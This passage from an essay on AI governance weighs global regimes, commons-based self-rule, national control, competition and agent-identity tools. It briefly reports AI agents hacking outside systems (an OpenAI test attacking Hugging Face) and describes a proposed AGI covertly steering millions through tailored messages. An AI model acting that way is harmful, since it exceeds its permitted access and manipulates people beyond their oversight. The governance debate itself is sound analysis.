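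Representation also separates governors from governed. Kelsen thought large states needed parliaments because most people have no time to write laws, so the work has to go to specialists, as it does in factories. But members of parliament can usually vote as they please until the next election, so he called it a fiction that their will is the people's will. He still supported parliaments, but wanted to narrow the gap with referendums, citizens' initiatives and closer control of representatives by voters.

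Many people affected by AI services have no representative. If a foreign company's AI agent wrongly blocks a Kenyan shopkeeper's payments, she can vote against her own government, but she has no vote in the company or in the country that regulates it. The global regimes proposed so far would not give her one either. Several writers on the global brain conclude that people should run the planetary network themselves, without a world state.

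### Last's global commons

The fullest political proposal of this kind, Last's (2017) *Global Commons in the Global Brain*, begins with automation. He expected robots, machine learning and networked devices to disrupt work and widen inequality on a large scale by about 2020–2025. He took this as a sign that a "metasystem" was emerging, a new level of control beyond both markets and nation-states. He understandably thought both would struggle. Markets give most people an income through wages, which is a poor arrangement if machines do the work and a few people own them. A state can tax and regulate what happens inside its borders, but automated networks and their owners operate across them. His dates have passed, and markets and states are still in charge, so he was wrong at least about the timing.

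P2P Foundation's *Typology of Global Commons-Lacking or Commons-Centric Institutions* reproduces the four options Last considered. One is to keep present institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, which he calls essentially anti-democratic. Another is to create an elected global state with a common currency and power to redistribute wealth. A third is to give up on global institutions and build self-governing local communities, but he objects that this would leave the existing institutions and the planet's shared problems untouched. He prefers the remaining option, "commons institutions" that people build from the bottom up.

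Last dismisses the global state too quickly. His example is the economist Thomas Piketty's proposal for a progressive worldwide tax on capital, which he treats in P2P Foundation's *Piketty's Global State as Global Keynesianism* as amounting to a global state. But governments could agree on such a tax by treaty and each collect its own share. Last's four options also leave out the linked institutions that Klein and Patrick favour, which are neither a world state nor a commons.

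A long extract in P2P Foundation's *Global Brain as Mechanism for the Global Commons* sets out what he wants instead. Land, water and forests, as well as ideas and languages, belong to the common heritage of humankind. People should have access to necessities because they are human, and the users of a scarce resource should manage it by direct democracy. His commons has two parts:

- The automated commons would run basic services such as farming, energy, transport, health care and education with automated machinery. Everyone would have access, nobody would own the machinery, and human labour would disappear where people wanted it to.
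- The collaborative commons would let people exchange skills, knowledge and goods through social networks, with reputation taking the place of money as the reason to trust a stranger.

In an automated bus service of this kind, passengers would pay no fare, machines would drive, and residents would decide the routes together. Last thinks automation has to come first, because people who no longer worry about food and shelter are free to share their time. He also wants to keep small elites from owning the knowledge that people have built into machines.

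Last expects the transition to be gradual and democratic, with no workers' revolution. Corporations would lose their influence over international politics, which would become more open, and multinational companies would turn into commons institutions. People would guide the network towards good ends by setting up suitable programmes and institutions, while leaving it free to find solutions nobody had planned. He acknowledges that many resources will stay scarce, that somebody has to set up and maintain the systems of access, and that powerful interests have opposite aims. He says his paper cannot fully solve the problem of establishing and managing a commons.

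Turning multinational companies into commons is the weakest part of the proposal. Shareholders would have to give up their property, be bought out, or have it taken by a government. Few will give it up voluntarily, and the other two routes need a state with a great deal of money or force. Users could build rival services, but the cost of compute makes that hard for the most capable AI. The plan therefore seems to need an unusually strong state to begin, even though it aims to move beyond the state.

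Recent experience is not encouraging either. Last saw sharing websites as the first signs of a collaborative commons and hoped AI would support new commons. Stalder (2026) argues in *The Decline of the Digital Commons* that digital capitalism partly absorbed the idea during the 2010s, and that the commercial rollout of AI now threatens many of the everyday practices that survived.

### An offer network with three people

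Last's collaborative commons needs a way for strangers to exchange things without prices. Ben Goertzel first proposed one, called an offer network, which Heylighen develops in *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*. People enter what they offer and what they want, and software looks for chains of exchanges that satisfy everyone in them.

Take three people. Ana repairs bicycles and wants bread. Ben bakes bread and wants guitar lessons. Chloe teaches guitar and wants her bicycle repaired. No two of them can make a swap, since Ben has no use for repairs, Chloe doesn't want bread and Ana doesn't want lessons. The network stores each offer as a rule of the form A → B, which means that the person will give B on condition of receiving A:

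- Ana: bread → repairs
- Ben: lessons → bread
- Chloe: repairs → lessons

The software starts with Ana's wish for bread and searches for a rule that ends in bread. It finds Ben's, which requires lessons. It then searches for a rule that ends in lessons and finds Chloe's, which requires repairs. Ana offers repairs, so the loop is complete. Ben gives Ana bread, Ana repairs Chloe's bicycle and Chloe teaches Ben. They need no money, and no authority tells them what to do.

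Such loops could make a large difference, because direct swaps are rare. Suppose 1,000 people, including Ana, each offer one of 100 things and want a different one, all at random. The chance that a given stranger has what Ana wants and wants what she has is 1/100 × 1/99, or 1 in 9,900, so she can expect about 0.1 direct partners among the other 999 people. But there are almost a million ordered pairs of strangers, and each has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a loop with her, so she can expect about one three-person loop. She can expect about ten four-person loops by the same reasoning, although many of them would need the same loaf.

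The three rules don't specify how much of each thing changes hands, or when. Ana might spend three hours on a repair and feel that one loaf is a poor return. If Ben bakes today and Chloe loses interest before next month's lesson, he gets nothing for his bread. Heylighen concedes that an offer network is still little more than a promising idea and that exact matches will be hard to find without money to make up the differences. He would fill the gaps with unconditional gifts, such as volunteer work and free information, and add a reputation score that rises when people contribute and falls when they abuse the system.

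Scoring people's contributions would bring back an authority. In the small communities without money that Heylighen takes as his model, neighbours know who gives and who takes, and they don't blame children or the sick for mostly taking. Among billions of people, software would have to make these judgements, and somebody would have to write its rules. That person would decide whether looking after a parent counts as a contribution, and how many complaints it takes before others stop giving someone food, which people with bad reputations can still buy in a money economy.

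Offer networks also can't settle disagreements about what everyone must live with. Heylighen gives the example of people who want to farm a piece of forest that others want to protect, and hopes that an intelligent system will find a trade-off or a solution that pleases both sides. Sometimes it will, but when no such solution exists, somebody has to decide whose wishes count for more, which a chain of swaps can't do. A rule about when AI agents may contact one another raises the same problem, because it works only if it also binds people who don't want it.

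### Governance without a centre

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, try to describe how people could make such collective decisions without a government. Under what they call "distributed social governance", people, machines and mixed organisations would group themselves by worldview instead of territory. A person could belong to several "virtual states" at once and leave any of them easily. Members would form a coalition for a task, contribute their own money or work to it, and dissolve it afterwards. For example, people who wanted to send astronauts to Mars would pay for the mission themselves, without taxing anyone else. If one organisation collapsed, others with overlapping functions would take over its work.

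Veitas and Weinbaum argue that hierarchies struggle in a closely connected world, where local shocks spread quickly, people's reactions feed on one another (traders sell because others are selling), and events move faster than anyone can process them. A hierarchy works best when the future resembles the past. When it does not, those at the top tend to restrict what everyone below may do, which leaves the system with fewer ways to cope with the next surprise. If the top fails, the whole organisation may stop. Veitas and Weinbaum consider a world government infeasible because it would add another layer to hierarchies that already struggle.

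Battaglia, Mei and Dumas (2018), in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence*, support part of this case. They argue that institutions always lag behind the behaviour they govern, because people can judge whether a rule works only after watching it for a while. But they expect this "governance deficit" in all human organisations. A coalition of volunteers would also have to learn from experience, and might forget what it had learned each time it dissolved.

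Veitas and Weinbaum want society to copy evolution, which tries many things, risks little on each, and keeps the few that work. They compare this to a ship lost at sea that sends small boats in different directions. Some boats never return, but one may find land. Their best example is open-source software, which volunteers write and anyone may use. Most open-source projects fail, and hardly anyone suffers when they do. One that succeeded is the Apache web server. Eight programmers started it in 1995, and by 2013 about half of the world's web servers ran it.

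The method works only as long as failures stay small. If each experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a worldwide disaster, then 1,000 independent experiments have a 63% chance of causing at least one. Veitas and Weinbaum give reason to worry about such disasters when they write that a person of fairly modest means could build a nuclear device, a lethal biological agent or a very damaging computer virus. If anyone can leave a coalition at will, people who dislike a safety rule can join a group that doesn't have it. Such a group poses the same problem as the careless tenth country in the argument for global rules, except that it has no territory or government to put pressure on.

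The scheme also contains an authority that they leave mostly undescribed. They want a common platform that keeps society running and protects the conditions of abundance, and supporting it is the only form of cooperation they make mandatory. Somebody would have to maintain this platform and deal with people who refuse to contribute. They concede that the new institutions would lack the formal legitimacy of elected ones, that human psychology would have to change fundamentally, and that they cannot promise everyone a safe or peaceful life. They even leave protection of the weak from the powerful out of the basic rules, because they don't want to impose one set of values on everybody. If an AI company blocked a shopkeeper's payments and she had no vote in it, she might well prefer a government.

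### Citizens and cells

*A philosophical and ontological perspective on Artificial General Intelligence and the Metaverse* (Schmalzried, 2024) bases its case for decentralised government on biology. A liver or a stomach has no "elite" cells that command the others, and neurons connect without a ruling group. Schmalzried admits that an embryo depends on "organizer" cells to direct its early growth. He suggests that governments have played this part in the growth of society and can now give way to networks of self-governing cities. Language models could help by reading hundreds of thousands of citizens' opinions and suggesting compromises.

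The comparison between cells and citizens fails where it matters most for politics, because citizens' interests conflict far more than those of cells. Nearly all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A liver cell's genes reach the next generation only if the body has children, so evolution has shaped cells to serve the body, and billions of them self-destruct every day as part of its normal functioning. Citizens have different families, beliefs and plans, and one can gain from another's loss. No decent government asks healthy people to die because society no longer needs them. Citizens who put their own interests first are taking part in ordinary politics, but the comparison likens them to cancer cells, which multiply and harm the body. Rulers who have described their opponents as a disease have usually gone on to try to eliminate them.

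The body is also a poor example of life without a commander. Schmalzried describes a hungry person with a broken leg, whose mind must decide for every organ whether to eat or go to the hospital first. In his scheme, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human being's, would make such decisions for humanity. It might send tailored messages to millions of people so that together they prevented a world war without any of them understanding the plan. People would vote on summaries of their experiences, and the AGI would learn from the results. Even with those votes, the divide between governors and governed would be far wider than under any parliament. The analogy does show that complicated order can arise without central direction, as it does in languages and markets, but this does not guarantee that the order treats its members fairly.

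### Ostrom's conditions for a lasting commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom offers better evidence because she studied people. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed well, some for centuries, with others that had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Neighbours could check by counting the cows. The villagers kept the pasture in good condition without selling it or handing it to the state.

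Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting cases had in common:

- The users know who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
- Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
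- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- Governments respect the users' right to organise themselves.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, groups work in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones.

Her third condition is close to Rousseau's idea, and her work shows that ordinary people can meet it. But she deliberately studied fairly small groups, of about 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource. The world's population is more than 500,000 times the size of the largest of these groups.

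It is also unclear what the commons would be for AI. Ostrom's theory concerns resources that are hard to fence off and that each user depletes. Copying a trained model doesn't use it up. Using a chip leaves less computing capacity for others, but its owner can easily lock it away. The closest equivalent to Törbel's pasture is probably the condition of the network, including its security and people's ability to trust the messages they get. Anyone who releases badly behaved agents makes the network worse for everyone else, and such people are hard to keep out.

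Some of the conditions could still be met at that scale. A worldwide network could settle disputes cheaply, as online marketplaces already do for millions of strangers. Software could monitor agents more closely than villagers monitor grazing cows, if the agents' owners shared their logs. Rules could suit local circumstances if each group wrote its own, although an agent that works in forty countries at once has no obvious locality.

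Other conditions are harder to meet. Schneider's network identification problem means that nobody may be able to say where the resource ends. Small penalties work in a village because the offender will still live there next year, but someone who loses their reputation online can often return under another name. Full participation would also take too long. If eight billion people each spoke for one minute in turn, the meeting would last more than 15,000 years. Experiments in public deliberation try to avoid this by choosing a small group by lot, but everyone else still lives under rules that other people wrote.

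Layered councils are the most promising answer to the problem of size. A few dozen households can manage one irrigation channel and send somebody to a council for the whole valley. If every group had 100 members and sent one of them to the next layer, eight billion people would need five layers. The delegates at the top would be several elections removed from almost everybody, so the gap that Kelsen found between voters and parliament would recur at every step. Letting groups instruct and recall their delegates could keep the gap narrower, though delegates with fixed instructions find it harder to compromise.

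### Enforcement and emergencies

Ostrom's condition about governments is awkward for writers who want to replace the state. Many of her successful groups lasted partly because a state recognised their rules or at least left them alone. Resilience's *Re-imagining the Polity for a Networked Humanity* (2016), an essay by a supporter of the commons, accepts this and says that self-governing projects do not form a political order by themselves, because they also need law, policy and infrastructure. In Bologna, residents and the city government jointly manage public spaces, green areas and abandoned buildings under a city regulation that gives them the legal authority to do so.

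The essay takes up the idea of a "partner state", in which government becomes one participant among several and relies more on information and persuasion than on command. This suits a neighbourhood garden, but it would do little about a company that keeps running dangerous agents because they make money. Members of a commons could refuse to connect with that company, and it would lose business if enough of them did, but they could not inspect its computers or make it pay the people it had harmed. That would take courts and police, who hold powers that other people do not have. A more modest kind of self-rule is still possible, in which the users write the rules and a state enforces them.

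The idea is harder to apply in emergencies, when people have to act before everyone has had a say. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days, and a worldwide assembly that met once a month could have missed the whole attack.

Rousseau answered this difficulty by borrowing from ancient Rome. He thought a state facing ruin might have to give one person supreme power for a short time. This dictator could suspend the laws but not make new ones, and the appointment had to end on a fixed date, which in Rome was six months away at most. A shared AI network could adopt a milder version. Its members might let a duty officer disconnect a suspicious agent for three days, require a vote of a larger group for anything longer, and publish each decision afterwards. The officer would then be using a power the members had granted. But someone must decide whether an emergency exists,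 and the obvious candidate is the officer, who also has the most to gain from declaring one. Short terms and later review limit the damage from this conflict of interest but do not remove it.

### The return of informal elites

Even if the members manage all this and abolish permanent offices, informal leaders tend to emerge. Jo Freeman, an American activist and political scientist, described this in "The Tyranny of Structurelessness", which began as a talk in 1970. Many women's liberation groups of the time rejected leaders and formal rules, but Freeman observed that they had leaders anyway. Friends talked between meetings, listened to each other more than to newcomers and settled matters in advance, without needing to plot. Because the group officially had no leaders, other members could not question the informal ones or vote them out, and the press chose its own spokeswomen for the movement.

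Open-source software, the favourite example of Veitas and Weinbaum, bears her out to some extent. The programmers behind Apache set up a foundation in 1999, whose members elect a board. People who can already change the code decide which other contributors may do so. This is a reasonable way to run a software project and has worked well, but it leaves contributors governing software that most of its users have no vote on.

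*A World of Views* also contains evidence for Freeman's objection. Veitas and Weinbaum report that the internet began as a network of roughly equal computers, but a few huge hubs, such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, came to control most of the traffic. They hope that newer peer-to-peer technologies will reverse this. They also point out that wealth is so unevenly spread that one person could in theory own more than everyone else together. Yet in their virtual states, projects would get whatever money and work individuals chose to give. A billionaire could fund a hundred projects while a cleaner gave an hour a week, so removing the government would take away the cleaner's equal vote without reducing the billionaire's wealth.

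Freeman wanted groups to assign particular tasks to particular people by democratic procedures, hold those people responsible, spread authority among many members and rotate the jobs, rather than go back to strict hierarchy. She also wanted everyone to have access to the group's information, money and skills. Rotation would be the hard part for AI, because few people can now read the logs of a thousand interacting agents and tell what went wrong. If only those few took turns, they would remain an elite. Training many more people would help, as would publishing the logs where that was safe. A network that followed Freeman's advice would still have governors, but they would have written powers and fixed terms, and members would know who they were and could vote them out.

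## The case for national control and competition

Opponents of both remedies reply that people can already vote out their national governments. They would leave decisions about AI with those governments, let companies and countries compete, and accept that rules will differ from place to place. They also fear that any authority strong enough to govern AI everywhere could become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

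### Consent and elected governments

Voters can remove a national government that ignores them, but they can't vote out the head of a world agency. To change the agency's policy, they would have to replace their own government, which would then have to persuade dozens of others. The political scientist Robert Dahl doubted in 1999 that international organisations could be democratic, because citizens have little control even over their own country's foreign policy. Changing the voting system would not solve the problem. If every state has one vote, the roughly 10,000 people of Tuvalu count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. If votes are allocated by population, India and China hold more than a third of them, and China's government has never faced a competitive national election.

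The US administration has made a version of this argument since 2025. That September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In a February 2026 speech in New Delhi, he said that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and warned that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

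In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly mentioned AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In his, President Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Kratsios put the argument from consent most plainly at the Security Council the next day: "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf" (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He told other countries to do the same for their own people.

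Instead of global rules, the administration wants other countries to buy American AI and run it under their own laws, which Kratsios calls "real AI sovereignty". A country would keep its sensitive data at home and support its own companies without trying to build every chip and model itself. American agencies would help poorer countries with the cost. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the American order on AI exports seeks worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models to keep the United States dominant, so countries that bought the technology would also import some of the rules that come with it.

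Kratsios also gave a figure that weakens his argument. He said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. So over 750 million people, like the Kenyan shopkeeper, have no vote in the country that regulates the companies they depend on.

Elected governments can also consent to common rules. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also answers to voters, and he called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. If a parliament ratifies a treaty and a later parliament can leave it, voters have consented to it much as they consent to national laws. The argument from consent is therefore strong against a body like MIRI's proposed Council of two, which could rewrite rules that bind nearly everyone, but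 weak against an ordinary treaty.

Concern about taking decisions away from American voters doesn't explain why Washington also avoids much looser arrangements. In autumn 2026 France tried to set up a G7 group to test advanced models and share information about incidents. The United States would not join the other six members in a joint statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment, according to UA.News' *USA nie poparły francuskiej inicjatywy dotyczącej bezpieczeństwa zaawansowanej AI* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe. A White House official called the plan vague and worried about needless bureaucracy. Such a group would have taken no decision away from American voters. Chatham House, a British think tank, offers the simpler explanation that the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to constrain them by international agreement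 when it can regulate them at home.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 best shows how the administration prefers to govern AI at home. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term has the same legal meaning as "AI" for now, so it does not refer specifically to the machines that MIRI wants to prevent.

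Trump signed the one-page document with the chief executives of five companies: Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed as well. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording of its "four layers of controls and audits":

- The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
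- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists people who attended the meeting without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories did leave open turning the four steps into law, and that Amodei described the document as only "a start".

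The Accord could still have some effect. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think such voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The signatories also promised to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

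Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that in October Trump chose Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which is to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as companies. The Justice Department has also set up a task force to coordinate cases under existing law. Its founding memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, calls for advice on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

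The Accord is a poor substitute for legislation when judged by the administration's own standard of consent. Americans elected the president who signed it, but their representatives in Congress did not vote on it, and the other six signatories run companies. The auditors report to the board of the company that hires them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing.

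The promise to prevent unintended hacking addresses what happened to Hugging Face, but each company checks only its own models. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could use those meetings to compare logs and test their agents against one another's, though the four steps don't require it.

### Learning from different rules

Nobody yet knows which AI rules will work, and a world with many governments can try several at once. The American judge Louis Brandeis made this argument for federalism in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. A world regulator that chose badly would impose its mistake on everyone, and no country would have different rules for comparison.

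In 1957, for example, a West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide, and dozens of countries let doctors give it to pregnant women. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety and refused to approve it. By the time the company withdrew the drug in 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, very few of them American. A world drug agency that shared the German view would have exposed many more American children.

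Rules can also be too strict, which worries the US administration more. Kratsios compares AI to nuclear power, which he thinks governments left unused for decades out of fear. If a world body bans a useful technology, people may never find out what they are missing, because they can't look abroad as they could under a national ban.

Suppose ten countries each set their own rule and each has a 20% chance of choosing a bad one, independently of the others. On average two will choose badly, and the chance that all ten do is about one in ten million. A single world regulator with the same 20% chance of error would also put an average of two countries under a bad rule, but there would be a 20% chance of all ten being under one at once. The advantage of separate rules comes afterwards, when the countries that chose badly can copy those that chose well.

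This works for harms that stay within one country. German thalidomide did little damage to Americans because the United States could keep it off the market. When harms spread, one careless country can hurt the others, and the chance that at least one of these ten chooses a bad rule is 89%. The argument from learning supports leaving hiring software, medical AI and school chatbots to national governments. For agents that can attack computers anywhere, governments would first need to agree on a minimum standard, then experiment with stricter rules.

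People also learn little from experiments unless somebody publishes the results. Under the Accord, six companies could hire auditors who each use a different method, which might be an excellent way to discover how to audit an AI company. But if the findings go only to each company's own board, the companies will learn much less from one another, and other governments may learn nothing.

### Rivals as a check

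Competition gives people a way to respond to bad governors besides voting. A customer who distrusts one AI company can use another, a researcher can resign and join a rival, and a business can move to a country with better laws. Rivals also have a reason to find and publicise each other's faults. A single global regime would have no competitor, so people who thought it lazy or corrupt would have nowhere else to go.

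Regulation can weaken this check by protecting the companies that already lead. If a safety licence cost $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay for it, but a start-up with $5 million in the bank could not. Kratsios makes this complaint about policies that focus on what he calls speculative risks, and he says they also shut out poorer countries. The concern is reasonable, although a rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power would spare most small companies.

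The economist Joseph Schumpeter extended the idea of competition to politics in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that the people do not govern in any democracy and would govern badly if they did. Rival leaders compete for their votes, much as firms compete for customers, and the winners govern until the next election. On this view the divide between governors and governed is useful, because voters know whom to blame. If everyone has taken part in a decision that goes badly, nobody loses office for it. This answers Rousseau only in part, since voters who can dismiss their rulers every few years still live under rules made by other people.

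Historians have long credited rivalry between states with helping new ideas find support. Among many independent rulers, one is likely to back an idea that the others reject. Christopher Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal, but the Spanish monarchs eventually agreed to back him. When China's emperors ended the great ocean voyages of the fifteenth century, no other authority in China could send a fleet instead.

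Having many independent decision-makers is a risk when a technology is dangerous. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a "unilateralist's curse": when several parties can each take a step that affects all of them, and each judges it separately, the one that most underestimates the danger will take it, even if everyone means well. Ten laboratories that can each release a risky agent resemble the monarchs Columbus approached, except that if one laboratory's project goes wrong, the other nine also suffer.

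Competition protects people who can see a danger and avoid it. Hugging Face could not have avoided the attack by taking its business elsewhere, because OpenAI's test harmed it from outside. Competition may also lead companies to hurry. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Rivals also do not always compete, as the German petrol stations with adaptive pricing software seem to show.

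### World government and permanent tyranny

An old objection to world government is that it would have no neighbours. A badly governed country usually has neighbours that can shelter its refugees, broadcast news to its citizens or defeat its army. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy that absorbed all other states would become a "soulless despotism" and later fall into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even with the danger of war, and expected lively competition to keep them in balance.

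Kant also distrusted direct self-rule. He argued that if the whole people both makes and carries out the laws, the majority can act against someone who disagrees, and no separate body can stop it. He therefore wanted representatives and an executive distinct from the legislature.

Kant only partly supports the case for full national independence. He compared states that refuse any common law to people who cling to a lawless freedom, and he thought a world republic was the rational goal. Since states would not accept one, he proposed a growing league of free states that would keep the peace and leave each member to govern itself. Such a league is closer to a limited regime than to a world state or unrestrained competition.

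The main term in the modern discussion, "singleton", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can control its territory and prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI system or even a set of global norms with effective enforcement. Bostrom thinks that a good one could end arms races and solve other problems that rival states cannot. He regards a repressive one as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's whole future, because nobody outside it could correct its mistakes. Most proposals for governing AI fall well short of a singleton. For example, an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could not prevent a great power from leaving.

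The economist Bryan Caplan explained how such a tyranny might last in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and Maoist China survived longer, but they softened after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. Richer and freer countries also helped to undermine both, since officials and citizens could see that life was better elsewhere. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign armies to fight and no freer countries for its people to compare it with. It would still have to manage the succession, but Caplan feared that technology might help by prolonging a ruler's life or identifying disloyal people early. Capable AI could make things worse by replacing the informers and censors who might otherwise change sides.

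Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand more. He wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". He also worried that fear of other catastrophes would lead people to accept a world government, and some people argue for controls on AI in roughly this way.

The number is little more than a hunch, and three regimes are a small sample. North Korea also complicates the theory, because its ruling family has held power since 1948, through two father-to-son successions, beside a much richer and freer neighbour that shares its language. Outside rivals do not reliably bring down a tyranny. Permanent totalitarianism is therefore more plausible, and having many separate states protects against it less than Caplan hoped.

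### Limits on a world authority

Defenders of a global regime can reply that they want an agency with one narrow task. A body that counts chips and reports what it finds has no army, police or taxes with which to oppress anyone, so its limited mandate answers the objection.

A narrow mandate reduces the danger of global governance but doesn't remove it if the mandate includes force, searches or control over research, because powers tend to expand. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court decided that this power covered an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than federal limits allowed, although he meant to use the extra on his own farm. MIRI's proposed regime would face stronger pressure to expand, because better algorithms would let developers do the same work with fewer chips, and the regime would have to search for ever smaller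 groups of them.

A federal design would divide power between a central body and its members, so anyone who captured the centre would still have to subdue the members. This too would reduce the danger without removing it. Germany was a federation when Hitler took office in January 1933, and a year later his government abolished the state parliaments. A federation protects its members only while they can resist the centre, so with AI, several countries would need to keep enough computing power and expertise of their own to check the central body's claims and, if necessary, refuse its orders.

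A right of exit addresses permanence most directly, because a regime that members can leave need not last forever. But members must be able to use the right in practice. The Soviet constitution gave the republics a right to secede, which was of little use until the central government was already collapsing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave with three months' notice, and North Korea relied on this clause. A usable right of exit therefore meets the objection about permanent tyranny, but it has a serious drawback, since the careless country that most needs restraint can also leave. It also helps governments more than people, because citizens oppressed by their own government gain nothing from its freedom to leave.

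The remaining reply is that competition could itself produce a singleton. Chatham House describes the United States and China as racing for an advantage that rivals could not match. Trump seems to agree, since he told the General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins and promised to keep the American lead over China. Anyone who expects the race to have a winner can't also count on rivals to keep that winner in check. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Security Council that no single nation or actor should dominate AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

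This shows that having no global regime doesn't guarantee that the world avoids tyranny, but it doesn't prove that a regime would be safer. Several companies and countries might stay close enough in the race that none could dominate the rest, and a lead of a few months may never become lasting control. The choice depends on whether a regime is more likely to become a tyranny than a race is to produce one, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability. The regime's design matters more than this general argument. A Council of two with the power to use force could become the singleton its founders feared, while an inspectorate that answers to many governments, none of which can change its powers alone, would be much harder to turn against the people it protects.

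## Whether rules can reach a network with no single owner

Any authority that governs interacting agents, whether a world agency, a national regulator or a council of users, has to identify an agent, trace it to a person or company, find out what it did, stop it and decide who pays for any damage. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed tools for each task. A hypothetical case helps show the limits of these tools.

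A pharmacy in Lisbon has an online shop that can answer 100 requests a second, of which ordinary customers use about 10. Three other businesses send AI agents to the shop: a price-comparison site to keep its listings current, a rival pharmacy to adjust its own prices, and a wholesaler to look for cheap stock. Each owner has told its agent to send no more than 40 requests a second to any one website.

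One Friday the pharmacy cuts the price of an allergy drug. The rival's agent matches the cut, the comparison agent rechecks the catalogue because prices are changing, and the wholesaler's agent detects the new listings and starts checking stock. Every change sets off more checks until all three agents reach their limits. The shop receives 130 requests a second, stops responding for six hours and loses €30,000 in sales. With only two of the agents, it would have received 90 requests a second and kept working.

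### Identifying an agent

The pharmacy sees a flood of requests from internet addresses, which can change and may be shared by several users. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose giving agents IDs. Each ID would belong to one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools, because the same model can behave well for one user and badly for another. The ID could carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use, and could link to the agent's legal owner without showing the owner's name to everyone, much as a number plate links a car to its driver.

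With IDs, the pharmacy would learn that most of its traffic came from three agents, and it could block one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) points out that when one service blocks a faulty agent today, the agent can still use others. If services shared a system of IDs, they could warn each other about faulty agents.

These systems are still at an early stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, began an initiative on standards for agents, which Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes as voluntary and led by industry. The initiative's current blueprint is the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to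 whoever launched it, permissions that its owner can withdraw, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that NIST is considering several existing standards, including OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. Chan and colleagues note that an OAuth token works for a single service, so it cannot be used to link an agent's actions on different websites.

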